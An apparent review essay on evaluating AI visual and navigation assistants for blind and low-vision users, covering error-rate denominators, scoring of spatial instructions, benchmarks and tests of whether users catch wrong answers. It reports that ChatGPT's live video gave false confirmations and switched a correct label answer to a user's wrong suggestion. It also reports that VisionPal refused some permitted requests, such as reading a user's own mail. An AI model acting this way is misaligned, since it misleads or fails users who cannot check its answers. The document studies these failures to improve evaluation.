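The scheme separates the two kinds of half-right answer in the lasagne example. It also separates refusals from technical failures, which need different fixes. Three researchers coded two participants' entries together and divided up the rest, and then one of them reviewed every code. Having two people code a sample independently would show how often they disagreed, for instance about whether an answer was complete.

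### How the denominator changes the error rate

The app gave 122 answers with false content, of which 43 were partially incorrect and 79 were incorrect. That is 22.2% of all 549 answerable questions, the figure that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report, and 26.1% of the 468 questions that the app answered. The first rate is the chance that someone who asks an answerable question will hear something false. The second is the chance that an answer the user has received contains something false, which is what someone needs to know when the app tells them the dose on a medicine box.

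The choice of denominator matters most when researchers compare an assistant that often declines to answer with one that rarely does. Suppose another app left 349 of the 549 questions unanswered and gave false content in 40 of its 200 answers. It would have given false content for 7.3% of answerable questions, a third of VisionPal's rate, but 20% of its answers would be false. Anyone who saw only the 7.3% would greatly overestimate the app's accuracy.

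Both published denominators leave out the 77 questions that could not be answered from the photos. Users often cannot tell that a photo is unusable, so they depend on the app to decline to answer. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues observed that the app tended to give confident answers even when text was unreadable. The error rate for all 626 questions would be 19.5% if the app had answered none of the 77 falsely, and 31.8% if it had answered all of them falsely. Coding these answers too would replace that range with a single rate.

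The error rate also depended on what people asked. Reading text and graphics was the most common request, with 156 answerable questions, and it produced the most errors. The app gave 64 correct or partially correct answers and 54 with false content, and it abstained 28 times. It therefore gave false answers to 34.6% of the questions, but these made up 46% of the 118 answers people received. The mistakes included wrong addresses, cooking times and medicine doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

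The app did better on other questions. It was fully correct on 58% of 121 requests to identify something, 68% of 104 requests to confirm something and 77% of 86 questions about a visual feature such as colour. About a third of its answers to questions about something's location contained false content, but there were only 21 of those questions. An overall error rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests. This app's rate would have been lower if people had asked about shirt colours more often and about letters less often.

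Most abstentions occurred when the app treated text or people as sensitive, and they had little to do with difficulty. The app was inconsistent about what it treated as sensitive. It would not answer one participant's question about eye color or gender, but it gave another a full transcript of a letter about his salary. A refusal may protect privacy in some settings, but it fails someone who wants to read their own mail. Companies have since replaced GPT-4o, but researchers can still use the coding scheme with newer models.

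### Comparison with an earlier app

Members of the same group had run a similar diary study with older technology. Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, gave 16 people an app that used a Microsoft image-description model from before large language models were widely used for this task. Users could not ask the app questions or have it read text to them. Their satisfaction averaged 2.76 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for VisionPal on the same five-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied".

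The trust scores are harder to compare. The earlier average was 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 4, and VisionPal's was 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Converting each to a position between the bottom and the top of its scale gives

(2.43 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.48 and (3.76 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.69.

The apparent large rise is uncertain because the answers on the two scales did not mean the same thing. The top of the older scale was trusting a description "to a great extent", and the top of the newer one was "extremely trustworthy". Gonzalez and colleagues had chosen four answers with no neutral middle because they wanted to know whether people would act on a description. That is a good reason, but asking both the original question and the new one in the second study would have allowed a direct comparison.

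The accuracy scores have the same problem. The earlier descriptions got full marks for matching how a person would describe the scene. Of the 316 descriptions, 101 did, and the average score was 1.96 out of 3. VisionPal's descriptions averaged 2.91, but they got full marks for containing nothing false, which a short, uninformative sentence can achieve. Some of the improvement is surely real, but how much is unknown. Running the old photos through the newer model and scoring both sets of descriptions by the same rule would measure it.

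The participants and tasks had also changed. The earlier participants came from the mailing lists of the National Federation of the Blind and did not need experience with such apps. VisionPal's participants came through an organisation in San Francisco and had all used similar apps. The newer app could also attempt requests that the older one could not, including the reading tasks on which it made the most mistakes. The rise in satisfaction shows that people valued the newer app much more, but not how much of the gain came from better descriptions and how much from being able to ask questions.

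### What satisfaction measures

People can mark an app down only for mistakes they know about. One VisionPal participant asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese. The app said there was none, but a friend nearby could see it, and the participant gave the answer a low trust rating. Without the friend, the participant might have been content with the answer and eaten the cheese. Another gave a satisfaction score of one because the app misread an aeroplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that low satisfaction scores often went with errors that users had noticed.

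A survey that appears right after the answer also records satisfaction before the user can find out whether the answer was right. A second question the next day, such as "Did the information turn out to be right?", would catch mistakes the user had discovered by then, but not those they never noticed.

Ratings in the earlier study could also be higher than the descriptions deserved, because people could sometimes work out what they needed from a poor one. Someone who owns only two tins, one of soup and one of dog food, may need only "a tin with a picture of a dog" to tell them apart. A researcher comparing that description with the label might still give it a low score for omitting the brand and flavour.

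Measuring only correctness misses other things users care about. The participant who compared the process to pulling teeth reported no errors in that entry, but she found it too much work to get the details. She told the interviewer that other apps gave her more information with less prompting. Other participants did not want to dictate questions in public. These complaints matter because people stop using an app that tires or embarrasses them, even if it is accurate.

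An inaccurate answer can also have some value. A passenger asked VisionPal about the order of the buttons above his aeroplane seat. The answer was partly wrong, but it helped him start to understand the panel, and he said that this kind of information could be "really life-changing". A satisfaction rating captures that reaction, which an accuracy code of "partially incorrect" leaves out. Evaluators would need both measures to decide whether the app is good enough for that task, since pressing the wrong button there might only call the cabin crew, while the same kind of mistake on a cooker could start a fire.

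Researchers can measure correctness and satisfaction separately, then sort each answer into one of four groups: correct and satisfying, correct but unsatisfying, wrong and unsatisfying, or wrong but satisfying. Correct but unsatisfying answers point to problems of length, effort or relevance. Wrong but satisfying answers are the dangerous ones, because a satisfied user may act on them. Counting them requires a separate rating for each answer. VisionPal's ratings each covered a whole entry of up to seven questions, so a satisfied user might have received six good answers and one that gave the wrong dose.

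## Testing spatial instructions

When an assistant tells a blind user that "the lift is five metres away at two o'clock", it makes several claims, some of which may be wrong. About a third of VisionPal's answers about location contained false content, but that rate doesn't show whether the app confused left with right, misjudged a distance or described something that wasn't there. This matters because some spatial errors are easier to recover from than others. A user who expects the lift after five metres will probably still find it after seven, but probably won't find it after turning left when it is on the right.

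### The parts of an instruction

Researchers can score seven parts of an instruction separately. The division below is a synthesis, not a published scale.

| Part | What to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Does it point to the target? | "On your left" when the lift is on the right |
| Distance | How far will the user have to walk? | "Five metres" when the lift is 12 metres away |
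| Reference frame | Is the direction relative to the user's body, the camera or the compass? | "Right" in the picture, but straight ahead of the user |
| Order of steps | Do the steps work in the order given? | "Turn right, then go through the door" when the turn is beyond the door |
| Timing | Does the user hear it early enough, and at a moment when it is safe to listen? | "Turn now", two steps past the corridor |
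| Landmarks | Can the user hear or feel them? | "Pass the red poster", when the floor also changes from carpet to tile |
| Safety | Could following the instruction cause harm? | A correct direction that leads past an open stairwell without a warning |

An instruction can leave out a part, such as the distance, without being faulty. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, found that the blind and low-vision people they consulted wanted distances in metres or steps. Kuribayashi, Shangguan and Ohn-Bar (2026), in *Time-Aware Assistive Navigation*, observed mobility guides directing ten blind people over video calls. The guides avoided numbers and used phrases such as "keep walking straight". Researchers should ask participants which form they prefer before marking down an instruction for not giving a distance in metres.

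Sighted scorers can easily overlook errors in the reference frame. Suppose a user's body faces the lift, but their phone points 30 degrees to the left. The lift appears on the right of the picture, so "slightly right" is correct for the camera and wrong for the user. A scorer who sees only the video will mark it correct. Compass directions avoid this problem because north stays the same when the user or the phone turns, but they only help people who know which way north is.

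### Clock directions and the size of a miss

To use clock directions, the user imagines standing at the centre of a clock face that lies flat on the floor. Twelve o'clock is straight ahead, three is directly to the right, six is behind and nine is directly to the left. The clock turns with the user, so after the user turns to face two o'clock, that direction becomes twelve. Many blind people learn the system in O&M training.

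A full circle is 360 degrees, so each hour covers 30 degrees. If someone walks the correct distance, *d*, in a direction that is wrong by an angle *θ*, they end up away from the target by

miss = 2 × *d* × sin(*θ* / 2).

If a clock-face direction is wrong by one hour, a person who follows it for 5 metres ends up 2 × 5 × sin(15°), or about 2.6 metres, from the target. At 0.6 metres, roughly arm's length, the error is about 0.3 metres. A person reaching for a cup can correct the smaller error by sweeping a hand across the table, but a person crossing a lobby may walk past the lift without touching anything.

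| Distance to target | 5° error | 15° error (half an hour) | 30° error (one hour) | Ten o'clock instead of two (120°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0.05 m | 0.16 m | 0.3 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 m | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 3.5 m |
| 5 m | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 2.6 m | 8.7 m |
| 10 m | 0.9 m | 2.6 m | 5.2 m | 17.3 m |

Even a correct clock direction can be 15 degrees out, because the assistant has to round to the nearest hour. A person aiming for the middle of a doorway 0.9 metres wide from 5 metres away needs a direction accurate to about 5 degrees. Rounding to the hour is precise enough only within about 1.7 metres of the door. From further away, the user also needs a wall to follow, a sound to walk towards or a second instruction nearer the door, and an instruction that offers none of these is incomplete even if its clock direction is right.

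The assistant must also know which way the user is facing. In *InSight*, Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a phone app that announces turns and obstacles in clock directions. They note that an error in the phone's compass shifts the announced direction by the same amount. In the app's online mode, a server corrects the compass by matching the camera picture to a street map. On its developers' benchmark, this method found the camera's heading to within 5 degrees in 90% of frames, but in only 80% of frames from a city outside its training data.

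Errors early in a sequence of instructions usually leave the user furthest from the destination. If the route is 5 metres forward, a right turn and another 5 metres, a user who starts 30 degrees off course but follows every later step correctly will end up 3.7 metres from the destination. The same error at the turn would leave them 2.6 metres away. Researchers should record the error at each step in degrees and metres, and note whether the user corrected it before the next step.

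### Rating instructions against photographs

In the simplest test, people rate a model's instructions without walking the route. Kim and colleagues gave models photographs of streets and rooms with requests such as entering a particular shop. Eight blind or low-vision people rated the replies over two rounds, six in the first and four in the second. They judged whether each reply would make them afraid, whether they could act on it, and whether it was concise and gave enough information. They preferred a fixed format with a short overview, the main obstacles and then the steps. They also preferred replies that a person had edited, although they did not know which these were.

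Then 25 sighted people compared 2,112 replies with the pictures, and two or three of them rated each reply. The researchers replaced the question about fear with items that sighted people could check by looking.

| Item | Scale |
|---|---|
| Direction accuracy | 5 = entirely accurate; 4 = one error; 3 = two errors; 2 = three errors; 1 = nothing accurate |
| Depth accuracy (metres or steps) | Same as for direction |
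| Response quality | 1 = free of invented details, irrelevance, repetition and illogical order; 0 = not |
| Safety and actionability | 5 = entirely safe and possible to act on; 4 = includes generic warnings, such as watching for cars; 3 = safe, but includes actions the user cannot do, such as "see"; 2 = possible to act on, but unsafe; 1 = neither |
| Sufficiency | 1 = strongly disagree that it gives all the necessary information; 5 = strongly agree |
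| Conciseness | 1 = strongly disagree that it is concise; 5 = strongly agree |
| Overall | 1 = useless; 2 = needs a lot of work; 3 = needs a little work; 4 = acceptable for BLV users; 5 = highly useful to them |

Kim and colleagues found that the models struggled to give precise directions and distances, but raters judged most replies entirely safe. The overall rating correlated most strongly with sufficiency (0.85) and least strongly with response quality (0.35). A reply could therefore seem complete and earn a high overall rating even if it contained an invented detail.

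Serious errors can still score well on these scales. A response loses one point for one wrong direction, whether that direction is off by half an hour on a clock face or sends the user the opposite way. A dangerous instruction scores higher on the safety scale if the user can follow it, although that makes it more likely to hurt someone. The response quality item combines invented details with mere repetition, so evaluators cannot tell from it how common either is.

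One reply that the researchers present as improved shows why separate checks are necessary. It puts a building at 11 o'clock, 15 to 20 metres away, then tells the user to "Turn right in the 10 o'clock direction", although 10 o'clock is on the left. The remaining steps total eight to ten paces, or about 6 or 7 metres, less than half the stated distance. The reply is neatly organised and easy to follow, but anyone who followed it would not reach the building. A scorer can catch both faults by drawing the steps on paper, without seeing the picture.

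Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a shorter scheme in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*. Two annotators recorded whether each reply identified the right destination, gave the best route and warned about obstacles. They did not combine the three into one score, so a reply that named the right chair but did not mention the table in front of it did not count as a successful instruction.

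The researchers also asked the models each question 100 times, using photographs in which they moved or replaced one object at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted chairs correctly every time in some evenly spaced arrangements of four and six, but was wrong every time in some uneven arrangements of three and five. A test with only one of these arrangements would have scored it at either 100% or 0%. When asked which of two chairs was nearer, some other models favoured chairs in certain positions. Testers can detect this bias by mirroring the picture. Companies have replaced all these models, but the method still works. However, the 3,400 replies came from only 34 combinations of scene and question, so a team with a limited budget would learn more from ten repetitions of 340 combinations.

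### When the right instruction is silence

Tests that use photographs cannot show whether an instruction arrives at the right moment. If an app takes two seconds to say "bicycle in two metres at eleven o'clock", a person walking at one metre a second will have reached the bicycle by the end of the sentence. Speech can also mask the sound of a car, so mobility guides give instructions before a crossing and stay quiet during it.

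Kuribayashi and colleagues built this practice into a benchmark called TIMELI, which contains about 67,000 video clips from a simulated city and 2,000 from real streets. At each moment, a model receives the view ahead, a rough route and a record of recent instructions, and must output either an instruction or the word "None", meaning silence. The correct output is "None" in 79% of the simulated clips.

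Because silence is usually correct, a model that never spoke would be right 79% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers use an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's instructions that were needed with the share of needed instructions that it gave. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a model that never speaks gets 0. A model that speaks constantly would get about 0.35 if the timing had to match exactly, but the benchmark accepts instructions up to a second early or late.

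Without special training, GPT-4o scored 0.45 from single images and 0.04 from video, and the best of the other models scored 0.58. A version of the open model LLaVA-v1.6 scored 0.79 after training on the benchmark's data, but 0.67 on real streets. These models are old by late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current products, but a team can run a new model on the same task.

The benchmark also compares the wording of each instruction with a reference answer, which is a poor way to detect dangerous mistakes. "Turn slightly left and continue walking" shares five of its six words with "Turn slightly right and continue walking". Kuribayashi and colleagues note that models often confuse left and right, so a separate check on direction would be more useful than a higher wording score.

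In a further test, a simulated pedestrian followed each model's instructions along 12 routes. Guided by the best version of LLaVA, it reached the destination half the time, with 0.6 collisions and 21 instructions a minute. The pedestrian had no cane or hearing to help it correct for a bad instruction, so the test is a harsh but useful measure of the instructions alone.

However, the combined score for these walks penalizes collisions too little. It multiplies success, progress and other measures, then takes the fifth root, so one collision a minute lowers the total by only 5%. The results should list collisions separately, next to the distance covered, because one version of a smaller model, TinyLLaVA, had no collisions simply because its pedestrian hardly moved.

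Silence may also mean that the assistant has failed. A user at a kerb cannot tell whether the app is staying quiet so they can listen or has lost its connection. TIMELI's trained models produce an unspoken reason with each output, such as "remain silent in junction", which lets researchers distinguish deliberate silence from failure. In a test of a commercial app, researchers can compare the app's log with the video and ask whether the user knew why the app had stopped talking.

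### What went wrong with ChatGPT's live video

Most of these problems came up when real users tried an assistant in real places. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, six blind and two low-vision people used the video mode that OpenAI released in December 2024 in nine scenarios. Four involved objects: describing a souvenir cup, telling two spice bottles apart, sorting four spray bottles, and choosing juice and chocolate by their labels. The other five were finding an umbrella in a room, finding the stairs or lift, describing a building's interior, finding a sheltered bench outdoors, and explaining a location to a driver.

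ChatGPT did well when the camera had a clear, still view. It correctly picked out the chocolate with the most cocoa and helped one man tilt a label to reduce the glare. But its directions were mostly wrong or unclear, and all eight participants complained about them. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her, although her camera pointed forwards and there was no staircase. It told another that the lift was behind a wooden door, then said it had guessed from the usual layout of buildings. It also lost track of turns, telling people who had already turned around to turn around again.

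False confirmations were harder for users to detect. One man asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label on a bottle he was rotating. It agreed, then said nothing through a full turn. Another participant held two bottles of ruby grapefruit spray, which ChatGPT identified correctly. When she asked whether the scent was peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and insisted that those words were on the label. ChatGPT also told people they were "almost there" after sending them the wrong way.

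Many instructions assumed that the user could see. ChatGPT asked people whether they noticed any signs or told them to check a label themselves, and it often kept doing so after they said they were blind. An on-screen warning against using the feature for live navigation disappeared quickly, and screen-reader users could not read it.

The study gives no success rate, because the researchers wanted people to explore the system and did not require them to finish every task. It is more useful as a source of test cases. A tester can ask an assistant to announce a sign when it comes into view, then pan the camera across the sign and see whether the assistant speaks. The tester can also ask about a sign that isn't there, suggest a wrong answer after the assistant gives a right one, and turn around halfway through a route. Newer products may pass some of these tests. Google's Guided Vision, for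 example, gives a running description without waiting for each question.

### Perceived and actual accuracy in StreetReaderAI

People can also ask for spatial information before they leave home. *StreetReaderAI* (Froehlich, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that lets blind people move through Google's street photographs with a keyboard and ask an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about what is there. Eleven blind people asked 816 questions. The model answered 703 correctly (86%), 32 wrongly (4%) and 26 partly correctly (3%), and declined to answer 54 (7%).

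In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026) report that participants rated the AI's answers as accurate but found it difficult to tell whether an individual answer was correct. Froehlich and colleagues found a bias towards trusting the AI even when it was wrong.

Both ratings make sense. The system answered 761 questions, 92% of them fully correctly, so a user who believed every answer would usually be right but would miss all 58 that were wrong or only partly right. Asking "How accurate was it?" at the end of a session cannot show whether participants noticed those errors. Researchers need to ask after each answer whether the participant thinks it was right, then compare the replies for correct and incorrect answers.

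Cars take the photographs from the road, so a café "to your left 16 metres away" is 16 metres from the car, while a pedestrian on the pavement may be much nearer or further away. The user can turn only in steps of 45 degrees, or one and a half clock hours. An answer can match the photograph and still be a poor instruction for someone standing outside the café. Scorers should check the answer against the street itself if the user is likely to walk there.

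### Testing whether people understand the layout

Someone can reach a destination without knowing where it lies in relation to other places. One participant in the study by Liu and colleagues commuted from another town to an accessibility centre and used a pharmacy five minutes' walk from the centre. She had always travelled to each place from home, so she did not know they were close together and would go home from the centre before setting out for the pharmacy. She had *route knowledge*, a sequence of steps from one place to another, but lacked *survey knowledge*, an understanding of how the places lie in relation to each other.

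Four kinds of test can measure survey knowledge. They work best on pairs of places that the assistant never described together, because the participant then has to work out the answer instead of repeating it.

**Pointing.** The participant stands with their back against a known surface, such as the entrance door, and points to places they cannot hear or touch. The score is the angle between the pointing direction and the true one. Random pointing gives an average error of 90 degrees. Researchers should average the errors without regard to left or right, because errors of 40 degrees left and 40 degrees right would otherwise cancel out. A separate average that keeps left and right can show whether the participant has mentally rotated the whole layout.

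**Distance estimates.** Evaluators must specify whether they are asking for the walking distance or the straight-line distance. Liu and colleagues cite research in which both blind and sighted people judged walking distance when the choice was left to them. Participants should be able to answer in their own units. One said that many people don't understand 400 feet, but "A half a block explained a lot for me." Asking which of two places is further away avoids units.

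In **model building**, the participant arranges labelled blocks or magnets on a board with a raised edge. Five places make ten pairs. For each pair, a scorer can check which place is further north and which is further east. That gives 20 relations, and a participant who guessed would get about ten right. The scorer should also try rotating the model, since the participant may have the layout correct but turned by 90 degrees.

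**Detours.** The researcher closes part of a route the participant has learned and asks them to reach the same place another way, with the assistant switched off. Someone who has memorised only a list of turns will struggle. This is the most realistic of the four tests, but it needs a safe site with at least two routes and someone responsible for safety. It also depends on general travel skill, so a poor result does not necessarily mean the person misunderstood the layout.

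People may already know part of the area, so researchers should give the tests both before and after they use the assistant. A comparison group that hears only turn-by-turn directions would show whether the assistant teaches the layout better than an ordinary navigation app.

### TouchingSpace

Liu and colleagues built TouchingSpace, which lets the user check spatial claims. It turns a laptop's trackpad into a map covering about 400 metres around a chosen place. Each point on the pad always represents the same point on the map. A hum grows louder as the finger approaches a place, and when the finger crosses its boundary, the pad vibrates and the system speaks the place's name. The user can also hold down a key and ask an AI model about the place under the finger.

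Before the study, the researchers tested the model, a September 2025 build of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with spoken questions about three of the maps. Its answers matched the map for 83.0% of 393 scored questions. It was right 98% of the time about whether a place was on the map, and at least 95% of the time about direction and distance from the finger. Its accuracy on the other types of question must therefore have been well below 83%. Users who knew only the overall figure would trust some answers too little and others too much.

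The figure also covers only questions that researchers could score from the map. In the study itself, 13 of the 14 participants asked about things such as opening hours, menus and prices, which researchers cannot check from the shape of a map. Measuring accuracy on the questions people actually asked would require checking those answers separately.

The 14 participants were aged 23 to 81, and eight described themselves as totally blind. Each explored a place they had suggested or chosen from a list, with no set target. Eight of the 14 checked a spoken answer by touch. One woman heard that a market was to the east and moved her finger east until the pad named it. The answer had not made clear which place the direction was measured from, so she then asked. Ten participants also found something by touch and then asked about it.

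Finger checks can go wrong too. The system told another participant that four places she had missed were to the northwest. She moved her finger over one of them without counting it and could not tell afterwards whether the mistake was hers or the AI's. A third participant misread a correct direction and trusted her memory of walking there instead. A study should therefore record how many people checked and whether each check reached the right conclusion.

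Checking answers by touch is also limited because the AI and the touch map use the same geographic data. If that data put a shop in the wrong place, the spoken answer would be wrong too, and the touch map would appear to confirm it. Users can discover by touch that the AI has misread the map, but they need a visit or another source to find out whether the map is right.

The evidence that people learned the layout is encouraging but informal. One participant traced two streets and correctly predicted where they would meet, which is close to what a detour test requires. At the end, seven of the 14 participants could describe a rough shape, some names or how the streets ran, but none gave a distance in feet or a precise outline. The other seven described nothing of this kind, and nobody took a pointing or model-building test, so the study cannot show how much the average user learned.

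A walking test would have missed one of the map's main benefits, which was helping people discover places. Seven participants named places they had not asked about, and a man who worked at the accessibility centre discovered a post office and a yoga studio a few doors away. Researchers can measure such discoveries by asking people to list the places they know in an area before and after using the map.

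### InSight

InSight tests whether people reach their destination. The user wears a phone on the chest and hears route directions and descriptions of nearby obstacles through open-ear headphones. Twenty-one visually impaired people walked three unfamiliar outdoor routes, one with Apple Maps, one with InSight running only on the phone, and one with InSight's online mode. Each route was about 300 metres long, with five turns and two crossings with traffic lights.

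Zheng and colleagues recorded six measures: success (finishing within 5 metres of the destination), final distance from the destination, time, collisions, requests for help and wrong turns. InSight did better than Apple Maps on all six. With its online mode, 18 of 21 participants (86%) succeeded, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 95%.

Unlike TouchingSpace, InSight was tested against a product that people already use, and its measures come from real walks. But the researchers tested each system in its own area, to stop people from carrying knowledge of a route from one system to the next. Everyone who used Apple Maps therefore walked the same route with it, and if that route happened to have a more confusing crossing, the app would look worse than it is. Rotating the systems among the routes would have avoided this problem and still prevented the carryover, because each person would still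 walk each route only once.

Some of the measures also leave gaps. The collision count excluded contacts by the cane, which is reasonable because a cane is meant to touch things. But if the cane hits a bollard that the app failed to mention, that is evidence about the app and should be counted separately. Interventions by the safety guard did not count as requests for help, so if the guard stopped someone just before a collision, the event might not appear in any of the six measures. A person who stops 4 metres from a door has succeeded by this definition, but may still need help to find the handle.

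All the participants used a white cane, none was over 49, and only three were classed as blind. Their skills and remaining sight may explain part of the success. But even a good cane user cannot avoid every obstacle. In an earlier observation for the same project, a blind man using a different app walked into an electric scooter that his cane had missed and nearly fell.

### Scoring the instruction, the movement and the outcome

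A blind or low-vision traveller can reach the right place after a bad instruction. In the ChatGPT study, a woman with some sight was looking for the entrance to a building, and the assistant directed her to glass doors that she could not see. When she asked for another landmark, it told her to head towards a bright area. She found the entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in, so her success was only partly due to the assistant.

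The following protocol separates these contributions. It combines methods from the studies above with practical additions, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Measure the site in advance. Record the true directions, distances, hazards and landmarks from each starting point, and include one route that people can complete without the assistant.
2. Film the walk, and record the time of each instruction and the headings of both the user's body and the camera.
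3. Have two people score the seven parts of each instruction without knowing whether the user arrived. They should mark each part as right, wrong, missing or unnecessary, and record errors in degrees and metres.
4. Have someone else describe the movement. Did the user follow the instruction, adapt it, ignore it or stop to check? Ask the user afterwards what they relied on, such as a wall, a sound, the cane, some remaining sight or a memory of the place.
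5. Record the outcome: arrival, final distance, time, body contacts, cane contacts and every intervention by the safety person.
6. If the aim is to teach the layout, add a pointing or model-building test after the walk.

Suppose the lift is five metres away at two o'clock. The same outcome can then have different causes.

| Instruction | Movement | Outcome | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two o'clock, five metres" | Follows it | Reaches the lift | The instruction worked |
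| "Ten o'clock, five metres" | Hears the lift bell and goes right | Reaches the lift | The user rescued a wrong instruction |
| "Two o'clock, five metres" | Drifts left in the open lobby | Misses the lift | The direction was right, but the user needed something to follow |
| "Ten o'clock, five metres" | Follows it towards the stairs | Safety person steps in | The instruction was dangerous |

Scoring the correctness of instructions separately from whether users arrive matters most when the participants are skilled. Suppose an assistant gives 100 instructions, 20 of them wrong, and users always arrive after a correct one. Experienced cane users might recover from 15 of the wrong ones and arrive 95 times, while people who have recently lost their sight might recover from five and arrive 85 times. A study of the first group that reported only arrivals would put the failure rate at 5%, although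 20% of the instructions were wrong and the second group would fail 15% of the time.

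## Testing whether users notice wrong answers

A skilled cane user can recover from a wrong direction by using evidence from walls, traffic noise and the cane. A user who is told the wrong flavour of a tinned soup has much less evidence to go on and may never learn of the mistake. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to determine separately whether anyone could have detected each wrong answer without sight, whether the user suspected it, and whether the user then confirmed it was wrong, because a single "error detection rate" combines all three.

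### Detecting, suspecting and confirming

Users can tell by touch that an app is wrong if it describes a tin of pears as a bag of crisps, but if it describes the tin as peaches, they need other evidence, such as a barcode reader or their memory of the shopping list.

Suppose an assistant gives a participant 20 wrong answers, 12 of them detectable without sight. She suspects nine of those 12 and confirms six. Her detection rate could be 30% (six of 20), 50% (six of 12) or 75% (nine of 12), depending on what the researchers count. It is more useful to report each group of errors separately. Eight could not be detected without sight, so only a more accurate assistant, or one that declined to answer, would have helped her. She did not suspect another three, although she could have detected them, and a spoken warning of uncertainty might have changed that. She suspected three more but could not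 confirm them, so she needed an easier way to check.

To find out which errors are detectable, researchers can tell two blind testers that an answer is wrong and let them try every way of checking it that participants will have, within the same time limit. Sighted researchers should not decide this alone, because they may not know what a person can learn from feeling a seam or hearing a rattle. The way of checking also has to be practical. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), which concerns question answering for science and engineering documents, points out that citing a source does not prove an answer is right. Checking the original PDF may also be impractical for a blind reader.

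Users can also mistake an assistant's error for their own. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, one person followed an AI's instructions for changing a JAWS setting and nothing happened. The user repeated the steps two or three times, "thinking maybe I missed something", before concluding that the instructions were wrong. An observer should therefore ask what the participant thinks has gone wrong, since someone who blames their own typing has not yet detected the assistant's error.

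### How blind people check answers

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how users check answers. The researchers interviewed 26 people in September and October 2023. One had low vision, 12 had light perception and 13 had no light perception. Before the interview, the researchers asked each person for examples of answers they felt confident about, unsure about and doubtful about, which gave them real cases to discuss.

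Participants said they learned to check answers by trying apps on things they already knew. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar didn't sell. Regular users also learned the typical mistakes of text recognition, such as "dot corn" for "dot com", and corrected them without thinking. They used several methods for less obvious errors.

| Route | A check that settled the matter | Where the route fails |
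|---|---|---|
| Memory and context | The user knew which brands the bar sold | The app read "10/01" as October 1st, a believable date, when it meant 10 January |
| Touch and sound | A packet that the app called ice pops felt like corn on the cob | Print, and packets of the same shape |
| A sighted person | A colleague confirmed that the staff room had a vending machine | Nobody is there, or the matter is private |
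| Another app or device | The user dialled the extension number that the app had read out and reached someone else's phone | Two apps described the same thing as a clock and a hat |

A study should record both the user's first reaction and their final judgement, as the vending machine example shows. The participant had worked in several schools and never come across a vending machine in a staff room, so they doubted Be My AI's description, but a check confirmed that it was correct. An assistant can also remove the evidence that a user needs. In the example of the misread date, the user could have considered both meanings if the app had read out the digits.

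Users can't reliably check an answer by challenging the assistant. One user asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was a white cane, and the app still called it a hiking pole. The same user said that ChatGPT normally accepts any correction, so its agreement doesn't show that the correction is right. Participants disagreed about confidence ratings. One thought a score of 80% would show when to find a human reader, while another objected that the app has no original document to compare its output with.

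Like surveys, these interviews miss errors that users never noticed, so they can't show how often checking works. The participants also used the apps daily or weekly, and only seven of them used Be My AI, the one app in the study built on a large language model. The interviews are more useful for deciding what a test must let participants do. They need to hold the object and use their own phone and other apps, or the test will understate how many errors they can catch. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, lists four factors that earlier research found to influence whether people check an answer: the context, the stakes, whether a check is possible, and how believable the answer sounds. A good set of test items varies all four.

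### Natural errors and planted errors

The simplest test is to wait for the assistant to make its own mistakes. Researchers don't have to deceive participants, and the errors are real. But a session may contain very few errors, and fewer still as assistants improve. In *Unseen City Canvases* (2026), blind and low-vision people asked an AI about public art, and only five of its 98 follow-up answers were inaccurate. At that rate, a researcher would need about 200 answers to collect ten errors, and would have to check all 200 for accuracy. Participants would also encounter different errors, so someone who missed three subtle ones couldn't be fairly compared with someone who caught three absurd ones.

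Planting errors lets researchers give every participant the same ten mistakes. However, researchers may choose errors that no real assistant would make, and they have to either mislead participants or warn them about the errors. One compromise is to collect real errors in advance. The team runs a current model on many photos of the test objects, taken by blind photographers, and keeps the wrong answers. During the session, the app plays these stored answers among correct ones. The proportion of errors is artificial, but a real model produced every mistake. Researchers must still tell participants at some point that the app was not responding to their own photos.

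Researchers who write their own wrong answers should change a single fact and keep the answer plausible, for example by calling a tin of tomato soup "lentil soup". The wrong answer should match the correct one in length, tone, voice and delay, because participants may otherwise spot it by a cue such as a faster reply. A pilot test can then show which errors everyone catches. A few undetectable errors are worth keeping as a control, because a participant who flags them as often as the detectable ones is probably guessing.

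*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI reviewers, used a correct and an erroneous version of each item so that an unusually difficult item could not distort the comparison. In a test with human participants, the assistant can tell half of them that a tin of tomato soup contains tomato soup and the other half that it contains lentil soup. The study also counted "right-reason hits", in which the reviewer rejected an answer and named the actual fault. A participant who rejects "lentil soup" because the tin feels too small for soup would not score a right-reason hit, because they have not identified the actual error.

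A workable test gives participants 40 answers, ten of them wrong, in random order after a few correct ones. One error in four is still more than most people meet at home, so participants may become unusually watchful. Asking "Was that right?" after every answer makes them more so. It helps to split the session in two. In the first half, participants do a task, such as sorting tins onto shelves, while the observer notes every spontaneous doubt and check. This shows what people notice without prompting. In the second half, they judge each answer explicitly, which shows how well they can tell wrong answers from right ones when they try. The analysis should also compare how each person responds to answers before and after the first error they catch, since suspicion usually rises then.

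The person running the session should not know which answers are wrong, because a short pause or a change in their voice could reveal an error, particularly to people who listen closely for such cues.

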